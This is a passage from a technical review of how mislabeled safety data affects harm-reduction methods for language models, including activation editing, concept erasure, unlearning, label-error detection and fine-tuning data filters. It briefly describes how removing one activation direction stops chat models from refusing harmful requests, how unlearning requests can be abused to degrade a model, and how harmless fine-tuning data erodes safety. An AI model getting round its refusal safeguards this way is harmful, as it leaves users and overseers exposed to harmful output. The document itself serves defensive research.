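ProFS beat DPO on three of the four models, but it raised perplexity in all four and made the output of Llama and Gemma noticeably more repetitive. Duan and colleagues did not swap any labels, so they replicated the drop in toxicity but did not test the resistance to label noise. The algebra applies to any model, but it depends on an assumption about μ that may not hold equally well in every model.

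### The corpus mean depends on the labels

Step 3 averages the texts *labeled* non-toxic. When annotators swap the labels in some pairs, toxic texts enter that average and μ moves toward the toxic group's mean. The edit stays exactly the same only if the two means point in the same direction. Uppaal and colleagues found that the directions were almost identical in GPT-2.

Swapped labels do little damage when the average toxic shift is small compared with μ. If the shift is perpendicular to μ and a tenth as long, swapping the labels in half the pairs turns μ by less than 3 degrees. If the shift is perpendicular and as long as μ, the same swaps turn it by 27 degrees. Developers can avoid the problem by computing μ from all the texts, regardless of label, because swapping labels within a pair doesn't change the combined set.

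Duan and colleagues describe this step only as "mean-centering" the differences. If they subtracted the average difference instead of removing the direction of μ, swaps could affect their version.

### Pairs that contain no contrast

The proof covers pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text whose labels are swapped. It doesn't cover pairs in which both texts are toxic or both are non-toxic. The differences within those pairs reflect topic, length and style, but little or no harm.

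Suppose harm contributes an average squared length of 4 to the differences in good pairs, and topic contributes 2.5 in all pairs, along a perpendicular direction. If 30% of the pairs have no contrast in harm, harm's average contribution falls to 2.8, which is still the largest. At 40%, it falls to 2.4, and topic's contribution becomes the largest. A developer who removes only the largest direction would then damage the model's knowledge of the topic and leave the harm direction in place. Removing the two largest directions would remove both harm and topic, but it would also reduce the model's capability.

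How common such pairs are depends on how the developer builds the dataset. If someone rewrites a harmless text into a toxic one, the likeliest clerical error is a swap. But many harm datasets consist of single labeled texts, which a developer has to pair up at random. At the error rates estimated for a balanced version of BeaverTails, 14.8% of "unsafe" labels and 11.6% of "safe" labels are wrong. Random pairing would then produce:

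- 75% correct pairs
- 23% pairs with two texts of the same class
- 1.7% swapped pairs

ProFS is vulnerable to the 23% but not the 1.7%. Existing preference pairs can be worse. In the PKU-SafeRLHF sample, both responses were unsafe in 82% of pairs.

ProFS can tolerate some wrong labels. Uppaal and colleagues note that the method worked even though some of the "toxic" texts in their data were not entirely toxic. They also used it to edit Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model to the original in 56% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the type of harm. These preferences are weaker evidence than they seem because the judge scored overall quality. For example, the edited model won a comparison in which it told a user who wanted to build a phishing site that they could try and would probably succeed, but would probably get caught.

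ProFS needs few enough pairs that people can check them all. With 50 pairs, it lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, close to the result with 500. A reviewer only needs to check that exactly one text in each pair is toxic, without deciding which one.

### The cost of removing the wrong direction

Even with correct labels, the strongest direction in a layer may be unrelated to toxicity. Duan and colleagues used 500 pairs to compute this direction for several layers of a small Qwen3 model. It corresponded to swear words in some middle layers, but to words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in the last layer.

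Removing the wrong direction can damage a model without making it less toxic. When random directions were removed from Qwen3-8B, its toxicity went from 45.2% to 46.2% and its perplexity rose from 10.6 to 13.8. The choice of layers also matters. When Uppaal and colleagues edited the first ten layers of GPT-2 instead of the last ten, toxicity rose to 74.6%, a much larger effect than any amount of label swapping had.

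A low toxicity score can also be a sign of a broken model. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped step 3, which protects the direction of common words, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but its perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense.

Duan and colleagues' own method, GLOSS, takes candidate directions from all layers and keeps those whose top words often appear on a list of offensive words. It reduced toxicity more than ProFS on all four models, with lower perplexity. Because the word list is independent of the pair labels, the filter can reject directions that come from bad pairs, but it would probably also reject a direction for veiled threats. As described, the filter also reintroduces a dependence on sign, because it checks the words at only one end of each direction, and singular value decomposition does not determine which end that is.

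A method that ignores the sign can also remove the wrong direction. If the pairs contrast harmful instructions with refusals, the main difference between them may be refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from the activations of chat models stops them from refusing harmful requests. A developer who uses such pairs to remove harm could therefore remove refusal instead, and correcting the labels would not prevent this.

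### Erasing a concept from activations

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes a labeled concept from activations without needing paired examples. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels. The method makes that covariance zero while changing the activations as little as possible.

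Let m be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and s = Cov(x, y) their covariance with a two-way label. In this case the LEACE formula simplifies to

x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

Only s involves the labels. With a false-safe rate of α and a false-unsafe rate of β, class-dependent noise multiplies s by 1 − α − β, as it does for a least-squares probe. That factor appears twice in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so it cancels. Given unlimited data, LEACE therefore makes exactly the same edit with noisy labels as with correct ones, even if most labels are reversed.

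The exception is α + β = 1, where the labels carry no information and s is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE then removes nothing. But s is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so LEACE would remove an arbitrary direction.

Removing the difference of means with the simpler formula x − (u·x)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction, is just as resistant to class-dependent noise, because the noise shortens the difference vector without changing its direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a single direction this way is a special case of LEACE, for activations with zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

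### Removal needs a more accurate direction than a probe does

With limited data, wrong labels slightly turn the estimated direction, and removal is sensitive to this error. If the estimate is off by an angle θ, removing it leaves a fraction sin θ of the distance between the class averages. The next table uses the imaginary model from the discussion of probes, which has 4,000 activation values. Before removal, an ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.998.

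| Texts in each group | Distance left, correct labels | Distance left, BeaverTails error rates | AUROC of an ideal probe afterwards (correct / wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 63% | 74% | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 29% | 0.73 / 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 7% | 10% | 0.58 / 0.61 |

With 750 correctly labeled texts in each group, the estimated direction has an AUROC of 0.99 as a probe, but removing it leaves nearly two-thirds of the harm signal. Wrong labels increase the remaining signal, but the shortage of data has a larger effect.

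Adding more data does not remove labeling errors that follow a pattern. In the imaginary corpus where profanity swayed the annotators, the difference of means was 0.6h + 0.4s, where h stands for harm and s for profanity. Removing that direction leaves 55% of the distance between harmful and harmless texts and weakens the model's representation of profanity by 17%.

If wrong labels leave some information about harm in place after erasure, the developer may not notice. LEACE guarantees zero covariance with the *recorded* labels, so a linear probe trained on them would find nothing, even though a probe trained on correct labels could still detect harm. Testing the erasure therefore requires new texts with carefully checked labels. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites evidence that such methods also remove useful information, so the test should include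 harmless tasks.

### Forget sets with wrong labels

*Machine unlearning* removes knowledge by further training. The developer supplies a *forget set* of texts the model should forget and usually a *retain set* of texts it should still handle well. Unlike removing a direction, unlearning gives a different result if the harmful and safe labels are swapped. A false-safe label leaves a harmful text out of the forget set and may put it in the retain set, where training preserves the model's knowledge of it. A false-unsafe label makes the model unlearn something harmless.

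In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error using facts about invented authors. For each of 20 authors, they divided 15 questions into three groups of five, covering facts the model had memorized and should forget, memorized facts that the forget set left out, and facts the model had never learned. They then trained the model to make the answers in the forget set less likely. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer's tokens after 60 steps. All three values were above 0.99 at the start.

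| Forget set | Facts in the forget set | Facts left out | Other authors (to be retained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized facts only | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Memorized and never-learned facts | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The model forgot the facts left out of the forget set hardly more than it forgot facts about unrelated authors. Adding never-learned facts to the forget set barely improved the intended forgetting and did much more damage to everything else. These results concern facts rather than harm labels, but they suggest that false-safe labels leave harmful knowledge in place and that some false-unsafe labels reduce general ability. An attacker could exploit the second effect. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which unlearning requests link common harmless words to forgetting, which makes the model worse in general.

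Low-quality text in the forget set does less harm than text that doesn't belong there. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked random words in texts about hazardous knowledge, or had a language model rewrite the texts. Unlearning worked about as well as with the original texts until they masked more than roughly 30% of each text. Every text still belonged in the forget set, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

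Unlearning can also repair a classifier after someone finds labeling errors. When only some of the bad data are known, the task is called *corrective unlearning*. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that even retraining from scratch without the known errors is an imperfect solution, because the unknown errors stay in the training data. For example, if a developer finds and removes 400 of 1,000 false-safe labels, the retrained classifier still learns from the other 600.

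*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) tested such a repair on a classifier trained with toxic sentences about LGBTQ people labeled as normal. One method, SalUn, reduced the share of these sentences still classified as normal to 13.7%, but it also substantially lowered accuracy on harmless sentences about the same groups. Another method, GDR, reduced the share to 20.5% and kept accuracy on the harmless sentences high. Several other methods preserved that accuracy but corrected few of the errors.

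### Training a part of the model to be removed

A developer who trains a model from scratch can prepare for missed labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. Texts labeled as unwanted updated only that part. The model processed some of the other texts with that part switched off and trained normally on the rest, including any unwanted texts the labels had missed. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved part to zero. The method builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which had already worked well with incomplete labels in a small model.

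One experiment removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabeled. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Filtering out the labeled Spanish instead would have left the model to learn from all 144 million tokens. The method works because the labeled texts first teach Spanish to the part of the model reserved for it, and the unlabeled Spanish texts then mostly update the same part.

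Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from an automatic classifier that contained natural errors. Their method removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It kept more knowledge of those neighboring subjects than the stricter filter did, but the model lost as much general knowledge as it would have from training with about 5% less compute. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, and neither experiment involved harmful text. In the Spanish experiment, a smaller share of the unlabeled text leaked into the rest of the model as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but current models are far larger.

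## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Most of the methods described so far are meant to limit the damage from wrong labels. A developer can also search for the wrong labels and correct or remove them. The search usually produces a list of suspect labels, many of which turn out to be right.

### What to do with a suspect label

When a label looks wrong, a developer can *relabel* the text, *remove* it, or *reweight* it to reduce its influence on training. A *soft label* replaces "harmful" with the probability that the text is harmful, such as 0.6. *Loss correction* changes the training objective and leaves every label as it is.

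Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 binary labels are wrong, and a detection tool flags 1,000 labels, of which 600 are wrong. The table shows the results of four ways of responding to the flags.

| Response | Labels left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Reverse every flagged label | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Remove every flagged text | 9,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
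| Have a reliable expert check every flagged text | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

If 600 of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all corrects 600 labels and makes 400 wrong. Reversal reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and crowdworkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags that Northcutt and colleagues got from confident learning. Removing the flagged texts creates no wrong labels, but it discards 400 correctly labeled texts, which tend to be the unusual or difficult ones that a harm classifier most needs. As a compromise, the developer can give each flagged text a soft label with a probability of 0.6 for the opposite class. This makes each label weak evidence, so the classifier isn't trained to be confident in a wrong answer.

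The best response also depends on how the developer uses the data:

| Use of the data | Suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | Relabel, use soft labels or correct the loss | The classifier predicts labels, so a correction can make errors cancel |
| Example responses for a chat model | Replace the response, or remove it | Any weight above zero still teaches the model to copy a harmful response |
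| Reward model or DPO | Reverse swapped pairs, drop ties, or correct the loss | A tie has no correct order to restore |
| Linear probe | Relabel, starting with the rarer class | A few wrong labels matter most where there are few examples |
| Steering vector | Remove pairs that show a different behavior, and retune | Retuning already makes up for most random swaps |
| ProFS | Remove pairs whose two texts belong to the same class | The order within a pair has no effect on the directions |

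### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

*Forward correction*, which Giorgio Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017, suits classifiers. The classifier estimates the true class, and the transition matrix converts this estimate into a prediction of what annotators would say. Training then compares that prediction with the recorded label. If pᵢ is the classifier's probability for true class i, and Tᵢⱼ is the probability that annotators give class i the label j, the loss for a text with recorded label j is

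−log Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ.

The matrix used earlier had a false-safe rate of 0.20 and a false-unsafe rate of 0.05. If the classifier gives a text a probability p of being harmful, the predicted probability that an annotator marks it harmful is 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.75p. The loss is −log(0.05 + 0.75p) for a text marked harmful and −log(0.95 − 0.75p) for a text marked safe.

Forward correction removes the bias toward "safe" on borderline texts. If annotators mark 80% of harmful texts and 5% of safe texts as harmful, they will mark a text that is 55% likely to be harmful as harmful only about 46% of the time. With forward correction, the loss is lowest when 0.05 + 0.75p equals 0.46, where p is the model's predicted probability that the text is harmful, so p is about 0.55.

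Forward correction also works better on individual texts than the unbiased loss, which can become negative and keep falling as the model's margins grow. The forward loss is never negative, and it is bounded when a label is wrong. As the classifier becomes almost certain that a text marked safe is harmful, ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit, but the forward loss never exceeds −log 0.20, or 1.61. Memorizing the wrong label therefore reduces the forward loss by less than it reduces cross-entropy.

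The same idea works for preference pairs. If m is the margin in the recorded order and ε is the flip rate, the loss is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. At a flip rate of 20%, a swapped pair with m = −4 has a gradient weight of 0.05, compared with 0.98 in plain DPO.

These corrections require an accurate matrix. Suppose annotators miss 60% of veiled threats, but the developer uses the dataset-wide miss rate of 20%. Annotators mark 40% of clear veiled threats as harmful, and the correction estimates their probability of being harmful as p = (0.40 − 0.05)/0.75, or 0.47, so the classifier still calls them safe. With a separate matrix for veiled threats, the expected share marked harmful becomes 0.05 + 0.35p, and the same 40% gives p = 1.

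In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a way to estimate such a matrix from a small set of carefully checked texts. The developer trains a classifier on the noisy labels, runs it on the checked texts, and averages its predicted probabilities separately for each true class. If 100 checked veiled threats get an average probability of 0.40 for "harmful", the matrix row for veiled threats is 0.40 for "harmful" and 0.60 for "not harmful". If the checked texts make up 1% of the dataset, the other 99% keeps its noisy labels.

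### Ranking suspects by a model's loss

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested a simple way to find wrong labels. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the labeled data, calculated its loss on texts it had not trained on, and sorted those texts from highest to lowest loss. A high loss means the model gives the recorded label a low probability.

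Testing a detection method requires data with known errors. Randomly flipped labels are too easy to find, so Chong and colleagues used errors from real annotators. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they replaced 5% of the final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed. They did something similar with part-of-speech labels for tweets. In a harder version of the tweet data, they gave every word the crowd's majority label, which differed from the expert label for about 20% of words.

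The next table shows the share of errors that a reviewer would find by checking the top of the ranking. The loss comes from an average of three fine-tuned models.

| Data | Number of items checked | Random order | Confident learning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 5% wrong | Same as the number of errors | 5% | 18% | 46% |
| SNLI, 5% wrong | Twice the number of errors | 10% | 32% | 68% |
| Tweets, 5% wrong | Same as the number of errors | 5% | 36% | 66% |
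| Tweets, 5% wrong | Twice the number of errors | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Tweets, crowd majority | Same as the number of errors | 20% | 44% | 48% |
| Tweets, crowd majority | Twice the number of errors | 41% | 63% | 65% |

Much of the gap between the last two columns arises because confident learning used predictions from an older, weaker classifier. Applying confident learning to the stronger models' predictions changed almost nothing, so the quality of the predictions apparently matters more than the formula that turns them into a ranking.

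The advantage nearly disappeared when the whole crowd made the same mistakes, because the model learned those mistakes. On new tweets, a model trained on the crowd's majority labels matched the crowd's majority label 89.3% of the time, but matched the experts' label only 82.0% of the time.

Chong and colleagues also checked natural label errors in film reviews. They found that the earlier check by Northcutt and colleagues was unreliable because some crowdworkers had spent too little time on the reviews to have read them. Under stricter rules for taking part, workers confirmed 541 (41%) of the 1,310 errors flagged by confident learning, down from 725 (55%) in the earlier check. When a single fine-tuned model flagged the same number of reviews by choosing those with the highest loss, workers confirmed 68%. None of these datasets concerns harm, and reviewers would probably disagree more often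 about harm labels.

### Ranking suspects by their neighbors' labels

Zhu and colleagues audited harm datasets with Docta, a tool they built to work without training a model. For each text, Docta counts how many of the most similar texts have each label. The text's score is the cosine between those counts and its own label, written as a one-hot vector. Suppose a text is labeled "safe" and, of its ten nearest neighbors, two are labeled "safe" and eight "harmful". Its score is 2/√(2² + 8²), or 0.24. If it were labeled "harmful", its score would be 0.97.

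Docta then ranks the texts within each labeled class by score and flags the lowest. It uses the estimated transition matrix to decide how many to flag. If Bayes' rule implies that 12% of the "safe" labels are wrong, Docta flags the lowest-scoring 12% of those texts. An error in the matrix therefore changes how many texts Docta flags but not how it ranks them.

After cleaning with Docta, the estimated false-unsafe rate in BeaverTails fell from 15.4% to 8.2%, and the false-safe rate from 11.1% to 7.0%. These drops are weak evidence that the labels improved. Docta changes labels that disagree with those of neighboring examples, and the estimator measures how often neighbors' labels disagree, so the estimates would fall even if every change were a mistake.

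### Filters that use a model's activations

Filters for fine-tuning data look for examples that would make a chat model less safe, whatever their labels. Choi and colleagues proposed one called SAFT, which finds the direction along which the examples' activations vary most. It scores each example by its squared distance from the average activation along that direction, on the assumption that harmful examples lie farther out than harmless ones. SAFT uses labels only for 100 held-out examples, which determine the cutoff score and how many such directions to use.

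The method is mediocre at detecting harmful examples. Its AUROC was 0.69 on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, 30% of which were labeled harmful. About 54% of the examples it flagged had a harmful label, and it caught 59% of the harmful ones. These rates imply that it removed about 530 harmful and 450 harmless examples, and left about 370 harmful ones among the remaining 2,000.

The fine-tuned models nevertheless became safer:

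| Examples removed | Harmful replies, Llama-2 chat |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| Those that the model itself called harmful when asked | 40.5% |
| A random selection, as many as SAFT removed | 37.5% |
| Those labeled harmful in BeaverTails | 32.0% |
| Those flagged by SAFT | 29.6% |

SAFT did slightly better than removing every example labeled harmful, even though it left hundreds of them in. Choi and colleagues suggest that it may have caught some harmful examples labeled safe. It may also have removed harmless examples that weaken refusals. Dataset size also matters, since random removal alone lowered the rate by 3.4 points in the table.

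Two later filters compare each training example with a small reference set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. One of them, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), scales each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and picks the layer that most affects how often the model refuses. It then scores each example at that layer by its cosine similarity to the average harmful answer minus its similarity to the average refusal.

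*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for compliance the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation of the refusals from that of the harmful answers. It scores each example by how much farther along this direction the response lies than the end of the prompt. The researchers removed the top-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, and fine-tuned models on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

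| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |

Filtering helped a lot, but every model remained much less safe than before fine-tuning. Some of the improvement may again come from training on fewer examples. When Li and colleagues compared LARF with random removal on coding, medical and math data, removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples lowered the rate of the most harmful answers by 0 to 6 points.

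Alpaca and Dolly consist mostly of harmless instructions. Even correctly labeled harmless examples can make a model more compliant, so the filters are not really finding wrong labels here. The filters also tend to remove answers in a particular style. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as riskiest for Llama 3.1, 872 were point-by-point answers, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000, and they were about two and a half times as long as usual. A developer who wants detailed answers may lose good examples this way.

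Both filters rely on averages of labeled examples, so wrong labels in the reference set could affect them. But Zhang and colleagues used only 100 pairs, which one person can check in an afternoon. Checking them affects how the filters treat all 10,000 training examples.

### Results before and after cleaning

Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and on labels that Docta had cleaned. They tested BERT on single items and Llama 2 on pairs of Anthropic conversations, where the task was to pick the more harmful one.

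| Training data | Test labels | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Same kind as in training | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| BeaverTails | Items where old and new labels agree | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic harmless, split into single items | Same kind as in training | 49.7% | 68.8% |
| Anthropic harmless, split into single items | Items where old and new labels agree | 48.0% | 63.2% |
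| Anthropic harmless, in pairs | Same kind as in training | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic harmless, in pairs | Items where old and new labels agree | 70.2% | 72.2% |

Comparing the rows where the training and test labels are both cleaned or both uncleaned does not show whether cleaning helped, because the two models were scored against different test labels. Cleaned test labels are easier to predict because they are more consistent with the labels of similar texts.

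The other rows test both models on the same labels, but they still favor the cleaned data because they leave out every item whose label Docta changed. Suppose Docta changes 70 of 1,000 test labels, 40 correctly and 30 wrongly. A classifier trained on cleaned labels may make the same kind of mistake that Docta made in those 30 changes, but the test no longer contains the items that would reveal it. The labels of the remaining items also mostly agree with those of their neighbors, and cleaning strengthens this same pattern in the training data.

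On BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and the red-team data, the gain on this favorable test was about one point or less. The gain on Anthropic's split data was much larger, from 48.0% to 63.2%, but splitting the pairs had made the original labels almost useless. If Docta compared training texts with test texts during cleaning, even coin-flip labels would show some improvement, because cleaning would give neighboring training texts the same label and the test would keep only the items whose coin flips matched it. Keeping the data in pairs avoids most of this problem, and Docta then flagged only 5.4% of the labels, compared with 15.1% after the split.

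The best evidence for Docta comes from a test on 2,000 Civil Comments, 1,000 that it had flagged for general toxicity and 1,000 that it had not. The researchers' own annotators decided the label wherever the old and new ones differed. Cleaning raised BERT's F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, from 47.3% to 53.9%, and GPT-2's from 41.3% to 55.2%. Nobody rechecked the labels that Docta had left unchanged, so the errors it missed stayed in the test.

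Cleaning has also helped with preference data. Xu and colleagues reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF pairs that a reward model ranked in the opposite order to their labels. After DPO on the original data, the model beat its pre-DPO version in 51.0% of comparisons, and after DPO on the edited data it did so in 55.7%. For summaries of Reddit posts, reversing 20% of the pairs raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The judge was a language model that weighed helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity together, so the gain on HH-RLHF may not be a gain in safety.

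Fujisawa and colleagues removed suspect pairs from HH-RLHF instead of reversing them, and found that plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original. Removal was probably the right choice there, because in many of those pairs both responses went along with a harmful request, so reversing the labels would still have left a harmful response marked as preferred.

When the errors are clear swaps, reversing the flagged pairs can work better than removing them. In the film-review test with 40% of 10,000 pairs swapped, Hölder-DPO flagged about 2,370 pairs at its default setting, and 93% of those were swapped. Removing them would leave 24% of the remaining pairs swapped, while reversing them would keep the full dataset with 20% of pairs swapped.

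Xu and colleagues also tested whether a few human checks work better when they go to suspects. They started with GPT-4o's labels for HH-RLHF, trained a reward model on them, and ranked the pairs by how strongly it agreed with each label. Human labels replaced GPT-4o's on some of the lowest-ranked pairs, and the researchers repeated the process several times. After human labels for 6% of the data, they trained a model with DPO:

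| Labels | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% |

The "human" labels were the HH-RLHF labels after the 25% reversal, so a reward model had edited them to be easy for a reward model to learn. Real annotators would give less consistent answers, so the advantage of targeted checks would probably be smaller. The procedure still needed the human labels. In a related test, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with them, but only to 75.7% without them.

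### Tracing a harmful behavior back to its data

A developer can also start from something the model does wrong and look for the training data behind it. Researchers at Goodfire studied OLMo 2, an open model trained with DPO, which had become more willing to answer dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They compared the change in the model's activations on such requests with the difference between the two responses in each preference pair, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining the model made the behavior rarer. Reversing the preferences in those pairs instead reduced it further.

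Retraining gives stronger evidence than a ranking alone because it tests whether the suspect pairs caused the behavior. But it doesn't show that the pairs were mislabeled, since an annotator asked to reward responses that follow formatting instructions could have labeled all of them correctly.

### How cleaning can add errors

Zhu and colleagues warn that their tool can change correct labels and make biases worse. This is most likely where annotators tend to make the same mistake. Suppose they wrongly mark 60% of veiled threats as safe, and a tool gives each text the majority label of its ten nearest neighbors, which are also veiled threats. The majority label is "safe" for 63% of the texts and "harmful" for only 17%, and the rest are ties, which keep their original labels. Cleaning would make the labels on veiled threats more consistent but raise the share that are wrong from 60% to about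 75%. Using a fine-tuned model's loss to find wrong labels has the same weakness, since the model learned what a threat looks like from the same annotators.

Cleaning can also remove rare examples that are correctly labeled. If a dataset contains only three examples of a new kind of scam, at least eight of the ten neighbors of each example are something else, perhaps ordinary questions about banking. The scam examples' correct "harmful" labels then get some of the lowest scores in the corpus. Automatic cleaning would delete the only examples of the scam, even though an expert would recognize it.

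Cleaning tools erase disagreement between annotators in the same way. If 40% of annotators consider a certain type of joke harmful, most similar examples are labeled "safe", so a cleaning tool changes the "harmful" labels to match. A classifier trained on the cleaned labels predicts a probability of harm close to zero instead of about 0.4. With a blocking cutoff of 0.1, it allows these jokes, whereas a classifier trained on the original labels would block them.

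Chong and colleagues caution against using a model to clean a benchmark used to compare different models, because the corrected labels favor models similar to the one that chose them. Cleaning validation data for a single project is safer, but the results are mixed. When they added 5% label errors to a film review dataset, correcting the validation labels led them to choose a model with 95.1% true accuracy instead of 94.2%. On product reviews, the same procedure led them to choose a slightly worse model.

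Training data can be unsafe even when every label is correct. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary toxicity filters miss harmless-looking examples that make a model less safe.

### How to spend 2,000 expert checks

Suppose a developer can pay an expert to check 2,000 labels. The table compares checking labels at random with checking those ranked most likely to be wrong, in two imaginary corpora with 1,000 wrong labels each. For the larger corpus, the ranked results assume that ranking by loss works as well as it did on SNLI. For the smaller one, they assume it works as well as it did on the crowd-majority tweets. The last column assumes the expert is wrong on 5% of texts.

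| Corpus | Checks | Wrong labels found by a perfect expert | Net reduction in errors with a 5% expert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 labels, 5% wrong | Random | 100 | 0 |
| 20,000 labels, 5% wrong | Ranked | 680 | 580 |
| 5,000 labels, 20% wrong | Random | 400 | 300 |
| 5,000 labels, 20% wrong | Ranked | 650 | 550 |

The first row shows zero because the expert introduces as many errors as they fix. A random 2,000 labels from the larger corpus include 100 wrong ones, of which the expert corrects 95, and 1,900 correct ones, of which the expert makes 95 wrong. Random relabeling doesn't help when the expert is no more accurate than the existing labels. Ranked checks still help because a third of the labels the expert sees are wrong.

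However, ranked checks can't show how many errors remain. After finding 680 errors among the top suspects, the developer could still have 50 or 2,000 left in the rest of the corpus. A better plan for the larger corpus is to check 400 labels at random first, then use the other 1,600 checks on suspects. The random sample would contain about 20 errors, which would put the overall error rate between roughly 3.3% and 7.6%. The 1,600 ranked checks would find about 590 errors, so the developer would give up fewer than 100 corrections to get this estimate.

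The random sample also tests the ranking. If 12 of the sample's 20 errors are among the top 1,600 suspects, then those suspects contain about 60% of all errors, with a margin of error from 39% to 78%. The other eight errors are worth reading closely. If most of them are veiled threats, the developer should use some of the remaining checks to have the expert read veiled threats directly, instead of using them all on the ranked list.

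For a chat model, the most valuable checks may not need a ranking. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, all 80 harmful responses that annotators missed were among the 180 remaining responses to harmful requests. A careful expert who read all 180 would find nearly all of the 80 and use less than a tenth of the budget.
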